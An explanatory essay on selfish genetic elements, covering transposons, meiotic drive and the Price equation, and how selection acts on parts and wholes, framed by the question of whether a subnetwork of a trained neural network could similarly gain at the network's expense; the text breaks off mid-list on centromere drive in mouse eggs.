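# Selfish genetic elements and cancer as precedents for parts that defect from the whole, and whether parts of a trained neural network could do the same

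## How selection can act on parts and wholes at once

The parts of an organism have their own lines of descent. Its cells come from earlier cells by division, and its genes come from earlier genes by copying. Most of the time a gene leaves many copies only if the organisms that carry it do well, so biologists can usually treat the organism as one unit and ask what helps it survive and breed. Selfish genetic elements are exceptions, stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission without helping the organism and often harm it. Transposons can copy themselves to new places in the genome (the organism's full set of DNA), and in meiotic drive one version of a gene gets into more than the expected half of the eggs or sperm. Similarly, in cancer one line of cells outgrows its neighbours and harms the body.

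Artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind most current AI, also have parts that grow stronger or weaker over time. Whether one of these parts could gain as a transposon or a tumour does depends on what made the biological cases possible. Here, a *part* is a lower-level unit, such as a gene, a cell or a piece of a network, and the *whole* is the larger unit it belongs to. A part *defects* when it gains in number or influence by doing something that makes the whole less successful.

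### Genes, chromosomes and the fair half

A gene is a stretch of DNA that influences some feature of the organism, usually by encoding a protein. The same gene can occur in several versions, called variants or alleles. Genes lie along chromosomes, which are long packages of DNA and protein. Almost every human cell has 46 chromosomes, 23 from each parent, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's glossary entry *Meiosis*. The two sets are very similar, so a person has two copies of most genes, which may be different variants.

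Eggs and sperm form through meiosis, two divisions that turn one cell with two sets of chromosomes into four cells with one set each. If they formed through ordinary cell division, which passes both sets to each daughter cell, the number of chromosomes would double with every generation. Which member of a chromosome pair ends up in a given egg or sperm is normally a matter of chance, so a variant that sits on only one of the two chromosomes reaches about half of the parent's eggs or sperm, as does the variant on the other chromosome. Because neither variant can get ahead of the other inside the parent, a variant becomes more common mainly by increasing the number of surviving offspring its carriers have, and fair meiosis thus ties the gene's success to the organism's.

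Most animals also set aside, early in life, a line of cells called the germline that will give rise to eggs and sperm. All the others are body cells, or somatic cells, and their lineages end when the body dies. A mutation in a skin cell can spread through a patch of skin, but it cannot reach a child. Because the cells of a tumour ordinarily leave no descendants in the distant future, Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, does not count their spread inside the body as selection proper. Other biologists describe the same tumour as a case of selection at two levels, among cells and among organisms. They disagree about what counts as selection, but on either view the cells of a tumour differ, pass their differences on to their daughter cells and multiply at different rates.

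### What selection requires

Those are very nearly the conditions that the population geneticist Richard Lewontin drew from Darwin's argument. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) wrote that a population evolves as long as its members vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and those differences are heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

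Lewontin's conditions require a correlation between parent and offspring, but no particular mechanism of inheritance. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are under selection as long as one divides faster than the other. The conditions also don't mention organisms, and Lewontin applied them to molecules, cells, populations and whole species. His simplest case was a population of bare molecules that met all three conditions in the laboratory of the American biologist Sol Spiegelman. A test tube held RNA (a chemical relative of DNA), an enzyme that copies it and the necessary building blocks. Copying errors produced variants, some of which replicated faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. Without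 it, both took 1.0 minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

The conditions for selection can hold at two levels at once, and selection at one level can oppose selection at the other. Lewontin's example is a red mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*. The mutation affects particles outside the cell nucleus, probably mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. In a cell with both kinds, the mutant particles suppress the normal ones and increase. But a mould with only mutant particles dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the mutant while selection among moulds favours the normal type, and the mixture persists. Few cases were this clear at the time, and Lewontin complained that theories of selection on units other than the individual had almost no direct evidence.

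His list is still the usual starting point. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited summary, although he proposes two replacements. Neither the list nor the replacements settle how strong selection is at each level when the levels conflict, which has to be calculated.

### Both levels in one equation

*Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard form of this conflict in the study of cooperation, a game between two players. A cooperator gives the other player a benefit *b* and loses a smaller amount *c* itself. A defector gives nothing and loses nothing. Two cooperators each end up with *b* − *c*, which is more than the zero that two defectors each get. But whatever the other player does, a player ends up with *c* more by defecting than by cooperating.

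George Price, an American chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found in the early 1970s a way to put both sides of this conflict into one line. In words: the change in the average of a trait from one generation to the next equals the covariance between wholes, plus the average covariance within wholes, divided by mean success. Covariance is a number that is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. In symbols:

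Δz̄ = [ Cov(W, Z) + E(cov(w, z)) ] / w̄

*z* is the trait of a single part, *w* is the number of offspring it leaves, and *Z* and *W* are the averages of *z* and *w* within one whole. Cov is the covariance across wholes, cov is the covariance across the parts within one whole, and E is the average over all wholes. w̄ is the mean number of offspring across the population. This form of the equation holds when all wholes start at the same size and offspring match their parents.

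Suppose there are two groups of ten. Group A has 2 defectors and leaves 1.8 offspring per member. Group B has 8 defectors and leaves 1.2 per member, because defectors reduce the whole group's reproduction. But within each group, a defector leaves 1.25 times as many offspring as a cooperator.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors at the start | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
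| Offspring per member | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 1.71 | 1.00 | |
| Offspring per defector | 2.14 | 1.25 | |
| All offspring | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Defectors' offspring | 4.29 | 10 | 14.29 |
| Defectors' share afterwards | 23.8% | 83.3% | 47.6% |

The defectors' share rises within both A and B but falls overall, because the group with few defectors produced more of the next generation. The equation gives the same result. If *z* is 1 for a defector and 0 for a cooperator, the average of *z* is the defectors' share. The covariance between groups is −0.09. The covariance within groups is 0.069 in A and 0.040 in B, or 0.054 on average. The sum is −0.036, and dividing by the mean success of 1.5 gives −0.024, which matches the fall from 50% to 47.6%. The positive within-group term measures the defectors' *local advantage*, which is how much better a part does than rival parts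 in the same whole, whatever happens to the whole.

Price's equation predicts nothing by itself because it is an identity, true by the definitions of its terms, as Gardner (2020) stresses in *Price's equation made clear*. Critics liken it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, and Gardner replies that a child who does not yet know the game needs exactly that information. The result in the example depends entirely on the figures 1.8, 1.2 and 1.25, and for a real gene or cell somebody has to measure such figures.

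Chuang et al. (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, built two strains of *Escherichia coli*. Producers made a signal molecule that leaked out and switched on resistance to an antibiotic in every cell it reached, while non-producers used the signal without making it. The team grew mixtures of the strains in different proportions in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers grew faster than producers within each mixture, but mixtures with more producers grew larger. Across 19 trials, the producers' share of ten pooled mixtures rose by about 10 percentage points on average.

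The paper's title refers to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. In a 2015 paper, Gardner thinks the label suits selection poorly. In the textbook cases a hidden third factor produces the reversal, whereas groups of cooperators grow faster because their members cooperate. The distinction matters because a real conflict between levels requires the part's behaviour to cause the whole's success or failure.

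The cooperators' gain may not last, though. Suppose the groups in the worked example never mix, and each group's output stays at 2 minus its share of defectors, the rule that gives 1.8 and 1.2 in the first round. The defectors' overall share falls from 50% to 47.6%, then to 45.9% and 45.4%, but it rises in the fourth generation and is above 50% again by the sixth. Defectors gain share within each group throughout, and eventually they take over both. Cremer and colleagues describe the same pattern in models of growing microbial populations, where a rise in the cooperators' overall share can be temporary. For the effect to last, the groups have to dissolve and re-form. Chuang et al. did this by diluting the pooled bacteria so heavily that each new group began with a few cells, whose mix varied by chance. Over several such rounds, producers rose from 10% of the population to more than 95%.

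The outcome also depends on how unevenly the defectors are spread among groups. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III*, measures this with a fraction *r*, the variance between groups divided by the total variance. Selection among groups has weight *r* and selection within groups has weight 1 − *r*. In the worked example, where the two groups started with 2 and 8 defectors, *r* is 0.36. If they had started with 4 and 6, *r* would have been 0.04, and under the same rules the defectors' overall share would have risen from 50% to 54.7%.

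An animal's body is near the other end of this scale. Nearly all its cells descend from one fertilised egg, so they start out almost identical, and selection inside the body has little variation to act on. Gardner (2015) argues that we should expect groups to look as if designed for their own success only where something, such as common descent from one cell or the repression of competition, has nearly abolished selection within them. Selfish genetic elements and cancers arise when some of that selection remains.

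### What "selfish" means here

A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that raises its own transmission by some means other than helping the organism. "Selfish" describes this result, because the element has no aims or foresight, and a transposon that kills its host dies with it. Richard Dawkins, who made the word famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), asked what a gene is "trying to do" only on the understanding that we could translate such talk back into respectable terms.

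Dawkins also used "selfish" more broadly than geneticists do. In his sense, any gene that persists is selfish, even one that makes a bird risk its life by giving an alarm call, because the genes around today are those that left copies. In the geneticists' sense, whether a gene is selfish depends on how it spreads. A gene that makes its carrier greedy, passes fairly through meiosis and spreads because greedy animals raise more young is not a selfish genetic element. An element can also be selfish without doing much harm. Many transposon insertions have little effect, and a few are useful to the host.

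In *Individuality and Selection Redux*, Prieto traces the distinction between replicators and interactors to Dawkins and the philosopher David Hull. A replicator is the unit that accounts for inheritance, typically a gene. An interactor is the unit that interacts with the environment and lives or dies there, typically an organism. Replicators ordinarily spread because of how their interactors fare, but a selfish genetic element is a replicator that also has another way to spread.

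### The question for a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are its parameters, and large networks have billions of them. Training usually starts from random parameters and many examples. The loss is a number that measures the network's error on the examples, and gradient descent lowers it in small steps. Each step calculates how much the loss would change if each parameter alone moved slightly, then moves all the parameters at once, each in proportion to its effect and in the direction that lowers the loss. A subnetwork is a subset of the parameters that together compute something identifiable, such as whether a bracket opened earlier in a text is still open.

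Price's mathematics doesn't rule out selection on parts of a neural network. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) recounts Price's view that selection can apply to collections of inanimate things as well as to organisms that reproduce. Lewontin's conditions are harder to satisfy because they refer to parents and offspring, and training a single network changes its parameters in place without producing any offspring. Success is also less clearly defined for a whole network than for an organism. It could be measured by low loss, or by whether people go on to keep, copy and use the network. Under either measure, the comparison with transposons and tumours depends on whether anything in training lets a subnetwork gain an advantage over other parts of the same network while the network as a whole does worse.

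## Transposons: DNA that copies itself within the genome

A cell copies each of its ordinary genes once before it divides, so these genes multiply only as fast as the cells and organisms that carry them. A transposon, or transposable element, can add extra copies of itself to the genome between divisions. This is *independent copying*, in which a part multiplies at a rate not set by the reproduction of the whole. The extra copies add up over many generations. Transposons make up 20% to 80% of many genomes, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Transposable Elements Found Responsible for Most Lethal Fly Mutations* (2026).

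### How transposons move

To use an ordinary gene, a cell first transcribes it, copying its DNA into RNA. The RNA leaves the nucleus, and particles called ribosomes use it to build the protein that the gene encodes. Transposons depend on the same machinery, but their proteins act on the transposons' own DNA or RNA.

A cut-and-paste transposon encodes an enzyme called transposase, which binds to short sequences at the two ends of a transposon, cuts the transposon out and inserts it somewhere else. This adds no copy by itself, but Blumenstiel (2024), in *From the cauldron of conflict*, describes two ways the number can rise. First, a cell copies its chromosomes stretch by stretch before it divides, so a transposon that jumps from a copied stretch into an uncopied one is copied again. Second, the cell can repair the gap at the old place using a matching sequence on another chromosome as a template.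 If that sequence still contains the transposon, the repair restores it at the old place while the original stays in the new one.

Copy-and-paste transposons, or retrotransposons, stay where they are and spread through RNA. The most common kind in mammals is the LINE (long interspersed nuclear element). The cell transcribes a LINE into RNA, and ribosomes build two proteins from it. One of these proteins returns to the nucleus with the RNA, cuts a chromosome, and builds a DNA copy of the LINE into the cut, using the RNA as a template. Another family of retrotransposons makes the DNA copy outside the nucleus, inside a virus-like particle, and inserts it afterwards.

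The two mechanisms differ in which elements benefit from the enzyme. A transposase binds to any transposon with the right ends, including broken (non-autonomous) ones that cannot make the enzyme themselves. A LINE protein usually attaches to the RNA it is being translated from, so a LINE mostly copies itself. Davies, Ågren and Foster (2026), in *Cooperation, competition and enforcement in transposon evolution*, call the first arrangement public replication and the second private. Private replication can still copy other elements. A short human element called *Alu* encodes no copying machinery of its own, but its RNA competes for the LINE protein so well that about half of the new insertions made with that protein are *Alu* copies.

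### The harm to the host

A transposon that inserts itself into a gene can disable that gene. Sarah Marion, lead author of the fly study behind the AZoLifeSciences report, expected single-letter changes or small deletions to account for most lethal mutations, but found that transposons did. Davies and colleagues attribute half of all visible mutations in fruit flies (*Drosophila*) to transposons.

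Copies can also do damage long after they insert. During meiosis, paired chromosomes exchange segments where their sequences match. Two copies of the same transposon match even when they sit at different positions, and an exchange between them can delete or duplicate the DNA in between or join parts of different chromosomes. This risk grows faster than the number of copies, because ten copies form 45 possible pairs and twenty copies form 190.

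The P element, a cut-and-paste transposon of fruit flies, can make hybrids sterile. If a male that carries it mates with a female from a strain without it, the element moves so often in the offspring's germline that their ovaries and testes may fail to develop. The reverse cross, with a female carrier, usually gives healthy offspring. Geneticists call this syndrome hybrid dysgenesis. The difference between the two crosses later helped geneticists work out how flies silence transposons.

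### From controlling elements to selfish DNA

The geneticist Barbara McClintock discovered transposons in maize in the 1940s. She traced broken chromosomes and changing colour patterns on the kernels to chromosome segments that moved. One segment, Dissociation, moved only in plants that also had another, Activator. Geneticists later learned that Activator encodes transposase, the enzyme both segments need to move. McClintock called the segments controlling elements because she believed they regulated genes as the plant developed. She received a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 1983.

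By then many biologists had come to a different view of why such sequences exist. Some lilies and salamanders have up to 20 times as much DNA as humans, and it was hard to believe that they needed 20 times as many genes. In April 1980 *Nature* published two consecutive papers that proposed the same explanation. W. Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza argued that a sequence which copies itself within genomes will persist without any benefit to the organism. Orgel and Crick (1980), in *Selfish DNA*, defined the purest form of such DNA as a sequence that spreads by forming additional copies of itself within the genome and makes no specific contribution to the organism's features.

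Orgel and Crick expected each copy to do very little harm. If the disadvantage equalled the fraction a copy added to the genome, a sequence of 1,000 base pairs (the letters of DNA) in a genome of a billion would reduce reproductive success by one part in a million, and selection would need several million generations to remove it. They saw more danger in unlimited spreading, which they compared to a cancer of the genome that would end with the extinction of the organisms that permitted it, but they added that nobody knew whether this had ever happened.

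### How much harm a spreading element can do

Two years later, the geneticist Donal Hickey used a population model to show that a transposon can spread even when it does major harm to its host (Hickey, 1982).

Suppose a population is stable, so each pair of parents leaves two surviving offspring on average. Fair meiosis passes an ordinary new variant to half of its carrier's offspring, so each carrier leaves one carrier in the next generation. If the variant reduces the number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s*, each carrier leaves only 1 − *s* carriers, and the variant disappears.

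Now suppose that the variant is a transposon that copies itself onto the matching chromosome from the other parent, or to so many places that every egg or sperm receives it. While it is rare, nearly every carrier mates with a non-carrier. The pair leaves 2(1 − *s*) surviving offspring, and all of them are carriers. The element therefore spreads if

2(1 − *s*) > 1, which means *s* < ½.

An element that costs its carrier almost half of its offspring can invade.

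The element also keeps spreading once it is common. Let *p* be the share of carriers among breeding adults. A child lacks the element only if both parents lack it, so before selection the share of carriers among the young is *p*(2 − *p*). *Maternal transmission as a microbial symbiont sieve* (2024) has the same expression for microbes that either parent passes on to every child. After selection, the share in the next generation is

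*p*′ = (1 − *s*) *p*(2 − *p*) / [1 − *s p*(2 − *p*)].

If the element starts at 1% and its carriers leave 20% fewer offspring, carriers make up 57% of the population after nine generations and over 99% after twelve. From then on, nearly every individual has this reduced fertility, and almost no individuals without the element remain to replace them. In terms of Price's equation, the element's advantage inside each carrier has outweighed the selection against carriers.

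A fitness loss of one half is the upper limit for an element that reaches every egg and sperm, and most transposons fall far short of that. *The Intricate Evolutionary Balance between Transposable Elements and Their Host* (2022) gives the usual rate in *Drosophila* as about one transposition per 10,000 copies per generation. If each copy makes *u* new copies per generation and reduces its host's fitness by a fraction *s*, it leaves (1 + *u*)(1 − *s*) copies, so it can spread only if *s* is smaller than roughly *u*. At the usual rate, the largest tolerable fitness loss is about one part in 10,000. A more harmful element needs a much higher rate, at least for a while, to invade.

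### What sets the number of copies

If transposition always added copies, genomes would fill up. Charlesworth and Charlesworth (1983), in *The population dynamics of transposable elements*, worked out when the number of copies settles. In their model each copy gives rise to a new one at rate *u* per generation, and the genome loses a copy at rate *v*, for instance when the cell cuts the transposon out (excision). Selection removes copies because individuals with more of them leave fewer offspring. If *n* is the average number of copies per individual and there are many places to insert, the change per generation is approximately

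Δ*n* = *n* [ *u* − *v* − *c*(*n*) ],

where *c*(*n*) is the fraction of its success that an individual loses by having one more copy. The number stays constant when *c*(*n*) equals *u* − *v*.

This balance requires each additional copy to do more harm than the one before. If every copy did the same harm, the bracket would have the same sign at every *n*, and copies would either increase until they filled all the available places or disappear. Exchanges between mismatched copies may make the harm rise in this way, since the number of pairs rises faster than the number of copies. The number of copies can also settle without any selection if *u* falls as copies accumulate, in which case the increase stops when *u* has dropped to *v*.

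The load on the host can be moderate. In an example by Charlesworth and Charlesworth with *u* = 0.01, *v* = 0.005, 124 possible sites and a success of 1 − 0.001*n*^1.5, the copy number settles at 12.6, and average success is about 95.5% of that of an individual with no copies. With the rates of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ that researchers had measured in *Drosophila*, the selection needed to hold the number steady is so weak that they thought it futile to look for it by comparing individuals, which makes it hard to check that selection is the cause.

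It also takes *u* as fixed, although *u* depends on the transposon's own sequence, which mutates. Davies and colleagues removed that assumption by considering a mutant transposon that makes one extra copy because it copies slightly faster. The mutant gains *r*, the probability that the extra copy is a copy of the mutant itself, but it also loses something because the new copy harms the host. At the balance point, one more copy reduces the host's success by about *u* per generation. The mutant shares a host with its new copy for two generations on average, because meiosis separates them with a probability of one half each time, so its total loss is about 2*u*.

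For a LINE, which copies itself, *r* is 1, and selection on the elements favours faster copying until *u* reaches one half. For a cut-and-paste element that shares its transposase with *n* copies, *r* is only 1/*n*, and the limit is 1/(2*n*), or 0.025 with 20 copies. In the simulations, elements that shared their enzyme coexisted stably with their hosts, and 9% of the copies in one run made no enzyme at all. LINE-like elements copied faster and faster until the host population died out. Davies and colleagues then used the literature to estimate how much transposons harm their hosts. Even after combining every kind of harm that applies to retrotransposons, they had to raise the estimate 200-fold to prevent extinction. Real animals have carried LINEs for a very long time, so the model implies that something else holds them back.

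### The P element invasions

Biologists have watched one transposon, the P element, enter two species. Most laboratory strains of *Drosophila melanogaster* descend from flies caught before the middle of the 20th century and lack the element, but wild populations now carry it. It came from a distantly related fly, *D. willistoni*, and spread through *D. melanogaster* worldwide within a few decades. In the 21st century it spread to *D. simulans*. Paulouskaya, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Levels of P-element-induced hybrid dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans*, note that in both species the strains collected before the invasion are susceptible to hybrid dysgenesis, as one would expect if the element was new to them.

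The spread is easy to reproduce in the laboratory. Good, Meister and colleagues (1989), in *Rapid spread of transposable P elements in experimental populations of Drosophila melanogaster*, started populations in which 1%, 5% or 10% of the genomes came from P-carrying flies, and the element spread rapidly over 20 generations.

Researchers studied the P element's invasion of *D. simulans* using separate lines, each bred from a single wild female caught in Florida in 2010. Between 25% and 44% of these lines carried the element, so the invasion was at an early stage. Robert Kofler and colleagues found that the element transposed at a high rate at first, which fits the burst that an invasion seems to require. *The genomic distribution of transposable elements* (2023) reports that in three of the lines, sequenced after two and six years in the laboratory, the number of copies rose to at least 11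 per set of chromosomes.

Researchers used the same flies to test whether a faster element ends up with more copies (*The Transposition Rate Has Little Influence on the Plateauing Level*, 2022). They founded populations of 1,000 to 1,250 flies from 202 of the Florida lines. Because P elements are less active in the cold, the researchers kept three replicates at 10–20°C for 100 generations over ten years and compared them with populations at 18–28°C. They concluded that the transposition rate hardly affects the number of copies at which the invasion levels off. In the Charlesworths' model, a higher *u* should produce a higher plateau, so the model does not seem to describe how this invasion ended.

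Selection on the hosts still affects a transposon while it is spreading. *Purifying selection shapes the dynamics of P-element invasion in Drosophila simulans populations* (2025) compares two sets of populations from the same Florida lines. The first set started soon after the flies were caught, with few P elements, and the second about four years later, when the lines carrying the element had gained more copies. The researchers found that selection against harmful insertions influenced the course of the invasion.

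The P element could spread in *D. simulans* without first adapting to this new host. The version found in *D. simulans* differs from the usual *D. melanogaster* version at one position, number 2040. *On the origin of the P-element invasion in Drosophila simulans* (2025) showed that the version without this change also spreads in laboratory populations of *D. simulans*. The comparison between the two versions is imperfect, because the changed version failed to invade the inbred strain used in the study and the researchers had to rely on older data for it.

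### How an invasion stops

Animals defend against transposons by recognising their sequence. Germline cells make short RNAs called piRNAs (Piwi-interacting RNAs), which bind to Piwi proteins. When a piRNA pairs with a transposon's RNA that has the complementary sequence, the Piwi protein can cut up that RNA before it leads to new copies. Inside the nucleus, piRNAs also guide chemical changes that pack the transposon's DNA so tightly that the cell stops transcribing it. This defence is an example of *suppression*, meaning any trait of the whole, or of its other parts, that removes the gain from defecting.

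Many piRNAs come from a few regions of the chromosomes that are full of old transposon fragments. According to the leading explanation, a new transposon jumps freely until a copy lands in one of these regions. The cell then makes matching piRNAs, which silence all the transposon's copies. Flies with such an insertion have fewer new mutations and leave more offspring, so the insertion spreads. A faster element would land in one of these regions sooner, but after about as many jumps, which would account for the similar plateaus in warm and cold populations. Hybrid dysgenesis has a related explanation. Mothers put piRNAs into their eggs, so a mother with silenced P elements protects her offspring, while a father passes on the elements without the piRNAs.

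Other experiments confirm that the defence is powerful. Davies and colleagues cite work in which mice whose Piwi pathway had been knocked out could not produce sperm, because transposons multiplied so much in the germline. Reducing Piwi activity in *Drosophila* ovaries raised the amount of transposon RNA up to 30-fold.

Still, piRNAs may not explain the end of every invasion. In *D. simulans*, Paulouskaya and colleagues found no correlation between the severity of dysgenesis and the amount of piRNA against the P element. In *Experimentally evolving Drosophila erecta populations* (2024), researchers injected the P element into *D. erecta*, a species that has never had it, and kept three populations of 250 flies for 50 generations. They concluded that the populations may have failed to build an effective piRNA defence.

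Broken copies may sometimes stop an invasion instead. P elements often lose part of their middle when they move. The remnant cannot make transposase, but if it keeps both ends, it can still move with enzyme from an intact copy. As remnants accumulate, they take up more of the enzyme, and intact copies multiply more slowly. In *Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions* (2025), researchers put the P element into a strain of *D. melanogaster* that lacked it and followed three populations of 250 flies for more than 100 generations. They proposed that remnants can stop the element from spreading even without piRNAs. This works only for elements that share their enzyme, as the P element does.

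Suppression by the host may be essential for LINEs. When Davies and colleagues added it to their model, the result depended on the stage at which it acted. If hosts blocked only transcription, transposons evolved to be more active, hosts evolved stronger suppression, and the burden of suppression eventually drove the hosts extinct. If hosts destroyed the RNA after transcription, transposons had to produce more and more RNA for each successful copy. The added harm to the host, and so to the transposon, eventually outweighed the benefit of faster copying, and the two sides reached a stable balance. Real hosts use both methods. The model lets transposons and hosts escalate without limit, which no cell could do, but its prediction of strong activity under strong suppression fits the high levels of transposon RNA in mammals, about 3% of germline RNA in mice and 15% in humans.

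### Does a transposon need sex to spread?

Hickey's factor of 2 comes from mating. In an asexual population, a carrier passes the element to all of its own offspring and no others, so it leaves 1 − *s* carriers relative to its rivals, and any cost makes the element decline. Sex also lets an element escape the damage it causes. Blumenstiel gives the example of a transposon whose new copy lands in an essential gene. In an asexual line the original copy dies out with the lethal one, but in a sexual species recombination can separate the two, and the original survives in other offspring. Zeyl, Bell and Green (1996), in *Sex and the Spread of Retrotransposon Ty3 in Experimental Populations*, predicted that a harmful element can begin to spread only if its hosts have sex. Baker's yeast is well suited to testing this because it can reproduce with or without sex.

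Sex also works against transposons, because shuffling chromosomes produces some individuals with many copies and some with few, which helps selection remove copies. Its net effect on an established transposon could go either way.

Bast, Jaron and colleagues (2019), in *Asexual reproduction reduces transposable element load in experimental yeast populations*, used existing data to compare transposon numbers in yeast populations with and without sex. Another team had grown four asexual and four sexual populations from the same ancestor for 990 generations, making the sexual ones mate every 90 generations. The ancestor had about 50 full-length transposons. That number stayed constant in the sexual populations and fell to about 41 in the asexual ones, which gained new insertions about as often but lost old ones faster. In simulations, Bast and colleagues could reproduce this result only by adding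 a gene variant that increased transposon excision. Such a variant spreads more easily without sex because it stays together with the genomes in which it has reduced the number of transposons.

In *Asexual Experimental Evolution of Yeast Does Not Curtail Transposable Elements*, Chen and Zhang (2021) reanalysed the same data and found that some samples had too few sequencing reads to count transposons reliably. The software misses many transposons when each position in a genome is read fewer than about 20 times on average. The asexual samples had fewer reads than the sexual ones, and their number of reads fell during the experiment. Once Chen and Zhang excluded the samples below 20, the decline in transposons was no longer significant. They also examined 40 other asexual populations with about 100 reads per position. Those populations had on average 452.48 transposons, whole or partial, at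 the start and 452.51 after 1,000 generations. The simulation was also flawed, because it assumed that at least 1% of cells had the excision variant at the start, although the experiment had started from a single clone.

The objections seem strong enough to set the 2019 result aside. The experiment also couldn't have tested Hickey's condition, because every population began with cells that already carried the transposons, so sex had no transposon-free genomes to spread them into. The yeast comparisons test whether sex maintains a transposon, and Chen and Zhang concluded that the influence of sex remains unclear. The evidence that harmful elements spread in a sexual population comes mainly from the P element.

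Comparisons between species don't settle the question either. In *No Accumulation of Transposable Elements in Asexual Arthropods*, Bast, Schaefer and colleagues (2015) compared five asexual lineages of water fleas, wasps and mites with sexual relatives and found no sign of a higher transposon load in the asexual ones. But as Chen and Zhang point out, such comparisons omit any asexual lineages that transposons have already driven extinct.

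### Insertions that became useful

Some transposon DNA now does essential work for its hosts, and McClintock turned out to be partly right about its role in controlling genes. Blumenstiel collects many examples. In mammals, a layer of fused cells separates the fetus from the mother, and the proteins that fuse those cells, syncytins, come from virus-like retrotransposons that several groups of mammals recruited independently. *SETMAR*, a gene in monkeys and apes that helps repair broken DNA, includes part of a cut-and-paste transposon. Hosts have also reused the piRNA machinery to regulate their own genes.

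Such cases are weak evidence that organisms keep transposons because they are useful. Selection cannot favour an element for a benefit that arises only later, whereas an element that copies itself fast enough will spread at once. The P element spread through *D. melanogaster* even though it made hybrids sterile. The useful cases also usually involve a single insertion that can no longer copy itself, so they don't explain the thousands of other copies. In 1980, Orgel and Crick expected hosts to find occasional uses for selfish DNA, but they thought most copies would sit in the wrong places to be useful. They suggested that insisting otherwise would be like supposing that humans had selected all their parasites for their own advantage.

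The chromosome ends of *Drosophila* are a harder case because the fly depends on the copying. Chromosomes lose a little DNA from their ends each time a cell copies them. Most animals rebuild the ends with the enzyme telomerase, but *Drosophila* relies on three families of LINE-like elements that keep inserting new copies of themselves there. Since the fly needs these insertions, the elements no longer defect, though their ancestors may have.

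## Meiotic drive: genes that take more than their fair share of eggs and sperm

A meiotic driver is a gene variant, or a block of neighbouring ones, that gets into more than its fair share of eggs or sperm at the expense of the variant on the matching chromosome. Unlike a transposon, it adds no copies of itself to the genome. McLaughlin and Malik, in *Genetic conflicts*, make the same distinction between selfish elements that over-replicate and those that distort transmission.

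Some drivers disable or kill the sperm or spores that carry the rival variant. Others act while an egg forms and raise the chance that their own chromosome ends up in it. The first kind acts mostly outside meiosis, but geneticists call both kinds "meiotic drive".

### Disabling rival sperm

The *t* haplotype of the house mouse, known to geneticists since 1927, is a block of variants covering about a third of chromosome 17. A male with one *t* chromosome and one normal one makes equal numbers of both kinds of sperm, but around 90% of his offspring inherit *t*, and in some cases up to 99% (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011, *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*). Females with one *t* chromosome pass it to about half their offspring.

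Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, attribute the bias to a poison and an antidote. Before meiosis, cells that will become sperm switch on at least four genes in the *t* haplotype. Bridges join the developing sperm, so the products of these genes reach all of them, whichever chromosome they carry. The products disturb SMOK, an enzyme involved in beating the tail. The *t* haplotype also encodes an altered SMOK that the poison does not affect. The *t* sperm make this version late in development and it stays inside them, so they recover part of their ability to swim. The normal sperm swim badly and are less likely to fertilise an egg.

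Segregation Distorter, a driver that geneticists found in *Drosophila melanogaster* in 1959, consists of two parts on chromosome 2. One is a shortened extra copy of the gene *RanGAP*, whose protein damages developing sperm. The other is the chromosome's version of Responder, a stretch of DNA made of repeats of about 120 base pairs each. According to *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (2025), only chromosomes with more than 100 repeats are susceptible. Developing sperm with such a chromosome fail to pack their DNA properly and never mature. The chromosome with the killer gene has few repeats, so the sperm that carry it survive without an antidote.

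Nobody yet knows how the protein acts on Responder. Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, compared RNA from flies with two versions of the driver and linked the killing to RNA that cells make from Responder, but they still describe the mechanism as elusive.

### Poison and antidote in one gene

Fission yeast has single-gene drivers. When two yeast cells mate, the fused cell goes through meiosis and forms four spores, each of which can grow into a new cell. Nuckolls, Bravo Núñez and colleagues (2017) showed in *wtf genes are prolific dual poison-antidote meiotic drivers* that one gene, *wtf4*, kills the spores that do not inherit it.

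*Veni, vidi, vici*, a review of these genes, describes how the cell can start transcribing *wtf4* at two different points. The shorter RNA encodes a poison and the longer one an antidote. The poison reaches all four spores, but only the two with the gene make the antidote, which moves the poison into the vacuole, a compartment where it does no harm. The two spores without the gene die.

The poison and antidote proteins differ only at one end, according to *Recombination shapes the diversification of the wtf meiotic drivers* (2026). A mutation in the shared part therefore changes both proteins at once, which may help the antidote keep working as the poison evolves. Some members of the *wtf* family have lost the poison and make only the antidote, which protects spores from other drivers.

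### Getting into the egg

Meiosis in a male normally yields four sperm. In a female, only one of the four products becomes an egg. The rest, called polar bodies, leave no descendants, so any feature that steers a chromosome towards the egg gives it an advantage at this stage.

Chromosomes move on the spindle, a structure of protein fibres that pulls them to opposite ends of a dividing cell. Each chromosome attaches to the fibres at its centromere, a region of repeated DNA that gathers the necessary proteins. In mice, a chromosome with a larger centromere reaches the egg more often than its partner with a smaller one. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*, a review of biased transmission in mammals, sets out how this happens:

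1. The spindle forms in the middle of the egg cell. Its two halves are alike at this stage, and large centromeres show no preference for either.
2. A few hours before the first division, the spindle moves to the edge of the cell. Signals from the chromosomes change the nearby edge, and signals from the edge then alter the fibres in the closer half of the spindle, making them less stable.
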